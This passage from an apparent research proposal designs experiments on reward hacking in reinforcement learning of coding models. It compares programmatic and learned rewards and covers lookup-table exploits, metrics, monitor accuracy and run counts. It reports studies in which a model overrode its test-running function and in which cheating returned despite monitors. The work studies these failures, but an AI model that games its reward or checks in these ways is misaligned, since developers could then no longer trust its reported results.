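Exploration varies separately. One change raises the group size from 16 to 64, and another uses a version of the starting model with a propensity of 2% instead of 0.1%. If the program accepts every lookup table, the expected number of rewarded tables per step is:

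| Propensity | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 5.1 | 20.5 |

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only above 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, so the conditions fall on both sides of that level. The larger group also reinforces a lone success more strongly, giving it an advantage of +7.94 instead of +3.87 when every other attempt fails. The larger group uses four times as many responses per step, so the researchers should also compare its results at step 150 with those of the smaller groups at step 600.

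### Measuring what the policy learned

Every 20 steps, the researchers would score responses to held-out problems with all four signals and with the hidden tests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar schedule and grades each response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It also tracks the training reward, because a method that seems to reduce gaming may only have slowed learning.

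The **hacked share** is the percentage of accepted responses that fail the hidden tests. For graded signals, a response counts as accepted if it scores above a threshold fixed before training. Scoring every response with the other signals also shows where the errors came from. Suppose a policy trained on the distilled network produces 100 responses that the network accepts. If 90 of them pass the example tests and 60 pass the hidden tests, the hacked share is 40%. The original program rejects ten of the 40 errors, so those come from the network alone, but it accepts the other 30.

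*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two similar kinds of reward error, mistakes in applying written criteria and omissions from the criteria themselves. The researchers used a panel of stronger models to find the mistakes, and asked frontier models to compare responses without the criteria to find the omissions. With a strong training judge on medical questions, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of newly credited criteria, and that share did not grow. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges that did not use them preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

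The criteria explain much of this reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and training made responses more complete but less concise and less accurate. The study shows that a better judge cannot make up for incomplete criteria, and its method of separating the two errors would work in the proposed experiment. But every reward came from a language model, so the study cannot compare learned signals with rewards computed by programs. It also had only one training run per configuration.

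**Reward without progress.** The second outcome is the share of total reward earned by responses that pass no more hidden tests than a function that always returns the same value. This is the most direct measure of hard gaming. A high hacked share alone does not establish hard gaming, because a program that fails one hidden test in 100 also counts as an accepted error.

**Abruptness of onset.** Researchers can count the steps it takes for lookup tables to go from 10% to 90% of responses. A fast rise does not prove a sudden discovery, because steady growth in log-odds can look abrupt on a chart of percentages. For example, if the log-odds of writing a table grow by 0.1 per step, going from 0.1% to 10% takes about 47 steps and going from 10% to 90% takes another 44. The analysis should therefore also use log-odds and follow individual problems, since an average can hide abrupt switches.

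**Length at equal correctness.** To measure drift, researchers would compare the lengths of correct responses from the starting policy and the trained one on problems both can solve. They would then subtract the change in length in control runs that use a thorough test suite, separate from the hidden tests, as the reward.

Length alone can miss drift that has moved to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length:

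reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens/100

Lamparth and colleagues ran four seeds at each of three values of the penalty weight λ. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their original levels. A researcher who tracked only length would have called the penalty a success, so the coding experiment should also measure comments, special cases and claims of correctness. Lamparth and colleagues trained only on a learned reward and did not look for discrete tricks, so their experiment covers only soft gaming.

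### What each explanation predicts

The last column of the table covers the interaction between the two factors, in which the effect of more training depends on exposure.

| Comparison | Signal explanation | Optimization explanation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program or distilled network, equal training | More tricks with the program, more drift with the network | Same form of gaming | Different only where the two accept different errors |
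| Binary or graded reward, equal training | More tricks with binary, more drift with graded | Same form of gaming | Differences that grow with training |
| Light or heavy training, same signal | More of the same form | Drift first, then tricks, under all four signals | Tricks only where the signal rewards them often enough |
| Small or large groups, low or high propensity | Little change in form | Tricks sooner with larger groups, little effect of propensity | Both matter, and their effects multiply |
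| Result that would refute it | The same mix of drift and tricks under all four signals at every dose | Only drift after heavy training, although the signal accepts lookup tables, or lookup tables taking over at the lightest dose | Onset unrelated to the expected number of rewarded exploits |

If lookup tables took over under both binary signals but neither graded one, the signal explanation would hold for the reasoning era's pass-or-fail checks but not for its switch from models to programs as the source of reward. A graded reward could also lead to lookup tables by another route, since hardcoding one of the four examples already earns a quarter of the reward.

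Researchers could test the interaction more sharply by reaching the same exposure in different ways. Suppose the program runs extra tests on 80% of the problems, so that lookup tables succeed on only 20%. A policy with a propensity of 2% and groups of 16 then gets about 1.0 rewarded tables per step, the same as a policy with a propensity of 0.1% and groups of 64 under the original program. If the product of propensity, group size and the tables' success rate is what matters, exploitation should begin after a similar number of steps in both cases, except that large groups reinforce rare successes more strongly.

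### What matching the errors takes away

The main difficulty is deciding which differences between signals the experiment should remove. Learned reward signals accept different errors than programs do, and this may be a large part of what it means for a signal to be learned. Reward models accept fluent nonsense because they learned from examples, but fluency doesn't affect a test suite, which only runs the code. An experiment that makes both signals accept the same errors removes this difference, so it can't measure the difference's effect.

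The matched version uses the distilled network to test whether learned and programmed signals lead to different gaming even when they start with the same errors. The unmatched version uses the preference model, with its own errors, to test whether developers who replace a program with an ordinary reward model should expect a different form of gaming. If only the unmatched version shows a difference, the signal explanation is right as practical advice, but the accepted errors cause the difference. If both versions show a difference, learning a signal from examples changes the form of gaming even when the initial errors are matched.

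Matching the overall false-positive rate would not be enough. Suppose lookup tables make up 2% of wrong responses. A program that accepts every lookup table but no other wrong response has a false-positive rate of 2%, and so does a network that accepts 2% of every kind of wrong response. But with about 256 wrong responses per step, the program would reward 5.1 lookup tables on average and the network only 0.1.

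In arithmetic experiments in *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Policies did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A fair match therefore has to cover each kind of wrong response, how often the policy produces it and how reliably the signal accepts it.

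Even a good match may not last. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% as the model producing them got stronger. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a reward correction on a fixed set of responses may not reveal its effect after optimization, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. They construct four starting policies for which a correction looks identical on the set. After optimization, the correction succeeds for one policy, succeeds with a side effect for another, moves the bias to another feature for a third and overcorrects for the fourth.

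They also found this problem when they tested a published correction for length bias. On a standard set of chat prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models then favoured shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. They advise testing a corrected reward under best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies. A test of whether two signals match needs the same precaution, because agreement on the starting policy's responses is weak evidence of agreement on responses that appear later.

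To keep the network in agreement with the program, researchers could run the program on the policy's latest responses every 50 steps and train the network on the new verdicts. If the frozen network led to drift and the updated one did not, the frozen network's errors on unfamiliar responses would be the likely cause. An updated network that agreed with the program on every response would have to produce the same gaming as the program, so finding no difference between them would not refute the signal explanation.

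Comments in the code raise a similar problem, because they can change the network's score but not the program's. Removing comments before scoring would make the signals more alike, but it would also remove a weakness that developers face when they use a learned judge. The main runs should keep the comments, and a smaller set of runs without them could show how much of the difference is due to comments.

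Researchers can also control the errors by planting them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for adding chosen biases to a language-model judge and studying how they trigger hacking. An experiment could add the same bias to a programmatic reward, for instance by making both the judge and the program accept any response with a certain phrase. CHERRL varies only the judge, so it doesn't include the programmatic reward needed for this comparison.

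### Exploits that are harder to notice

Researchers can easily recognize a lookup table as an exploit, but they may mistake a subtle appeal to a network's preferences for ordinary code. This could create a false difference between the signals. If half of the responses under each signal were exploits, and researchers recognized 90% of them under the program but only 40% under the network, they would report exploit rates of 45% and 20%.

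Some kinds of reward hack can be much harder to detect than others. In *Checking the Checkers*, comparing ten attempts at a time raised a detector's average score on synthetic coding hacks from 0.45 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on semantic hacks stayed between 0.0 and 0.4. The CHERRL paper also describes exploits of rubric-based rewards, such as self-praise and sycophancy, as harder to detect than rule-gaming.

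The hidden tests partly solve this problem, because they measure whether the code works even if nobody recognizes the exploit. People still have to decide whether a failure is a trick or an ordinary mistake. They should read the same number of responses from each condition without knowing which signal trained the policy, and some of those responses should contain planted exploits to estimate how many the readers miss. With a sample of 400 accepted responses from one policy, researchers could estimate the share that are hacked to within about five percentage points.

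### How many runs the experiment needs

Chance has a large effect on whether a policy finds an exploit. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, five of ten seeds collapsed under the same judge, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. An open-source coding testbed for training interventions, released in December 2025, had similar problems. Its loophole let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model replace the function that ran the tests. Cheating rose from 0.09% of responses before training to about 79% after 200 steps.

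The developers then added monitors that penalized or discarded responses they flagged as cheating, with three runs per condition. In most runs, cheating either almost disappeared or rose to between 40% and 60%. Penalties from a monitor with 80% accuracy during training prevented cheating in all three runs, but cheating returned in one run when the penalties came from a monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors. This is further evidence that overall accuracy is a poor basis for matching two signals. The factorial experiment could reuse the testbed's loophole, gold measure and code. But the testbed's monitors modify the reward from a program that the policy can override, and no condition replaces that program with a model.

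Ten seeds per condition would give the following design:

| Part of the experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| Four signals, with and without a KL penalty | 80 |
| Four signals, three further combinations of group size and propensity | 120 |
| Program that accepts lookup tables on only 20% of problems, two group sizes | 20 |
| Preference model, continuous and cut | 20 |
| Distilled network with regular updates, binary and graded | 20 |
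| Controls with a thorough test suite and with random rewards | 20 |
| Total | 280 |

SimHack had 325 runs, so this number of runs is realistic, but these runs are longer and would produce about 84 million responses, more than four times as many as SimHack produced.

Even this design could miss moderate effects. If lookup tables took over in two of ten runs with one signal and eight of ten with another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.02. With three and eight, it would be 0.07. Comparing both program signals with both network signals gives 20 runs on each side, which makes an effect of the source easier to detect. An interaction needs about four times as many runs as a main effect of the same size, because it is a difference between two differences.

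Showing that a factor has little effect would be harder still. Researchers might need about 190 runs per signal to establish that two signals differ by less than ten percentage points in how often tricks take over. Continuous outcomes, such as the hacked share or the growth in log-odds, would probably need fewer. Before training begins, the researchers should choose the main comparisons and the smallest difference that matters. A second team should repeat those comparisons with its own code, because the damage Arunkumar and colleagues measured changed a lot in another implementation.

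### From small models to large ones

A result from one 4-billion-parameter model might not apply to others. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. This is why the random-reward control matters. In one experiment the survey cites, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's benchmark accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but random rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. Researchers still disagree about why. The comparison between the program and its distilled copy should therefore include at least one other model family.

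Larger models may also find exploits that the small ones never produce, and a model fine-tuned to write lookup tables may not behave like one that develops the tendency naturally. In the most useful test, researchers would measure a larger model's propensities and each signal's false-positive rates before training, then use the small-model results to predict which exploit will appear first and under which signals. If the predictions failed, capability probably changes something that experiments on small models could not reveal. Successful predictions would still cover only policies that write text, because fixing grader access excludes agents that can search for ways to reach the grader.
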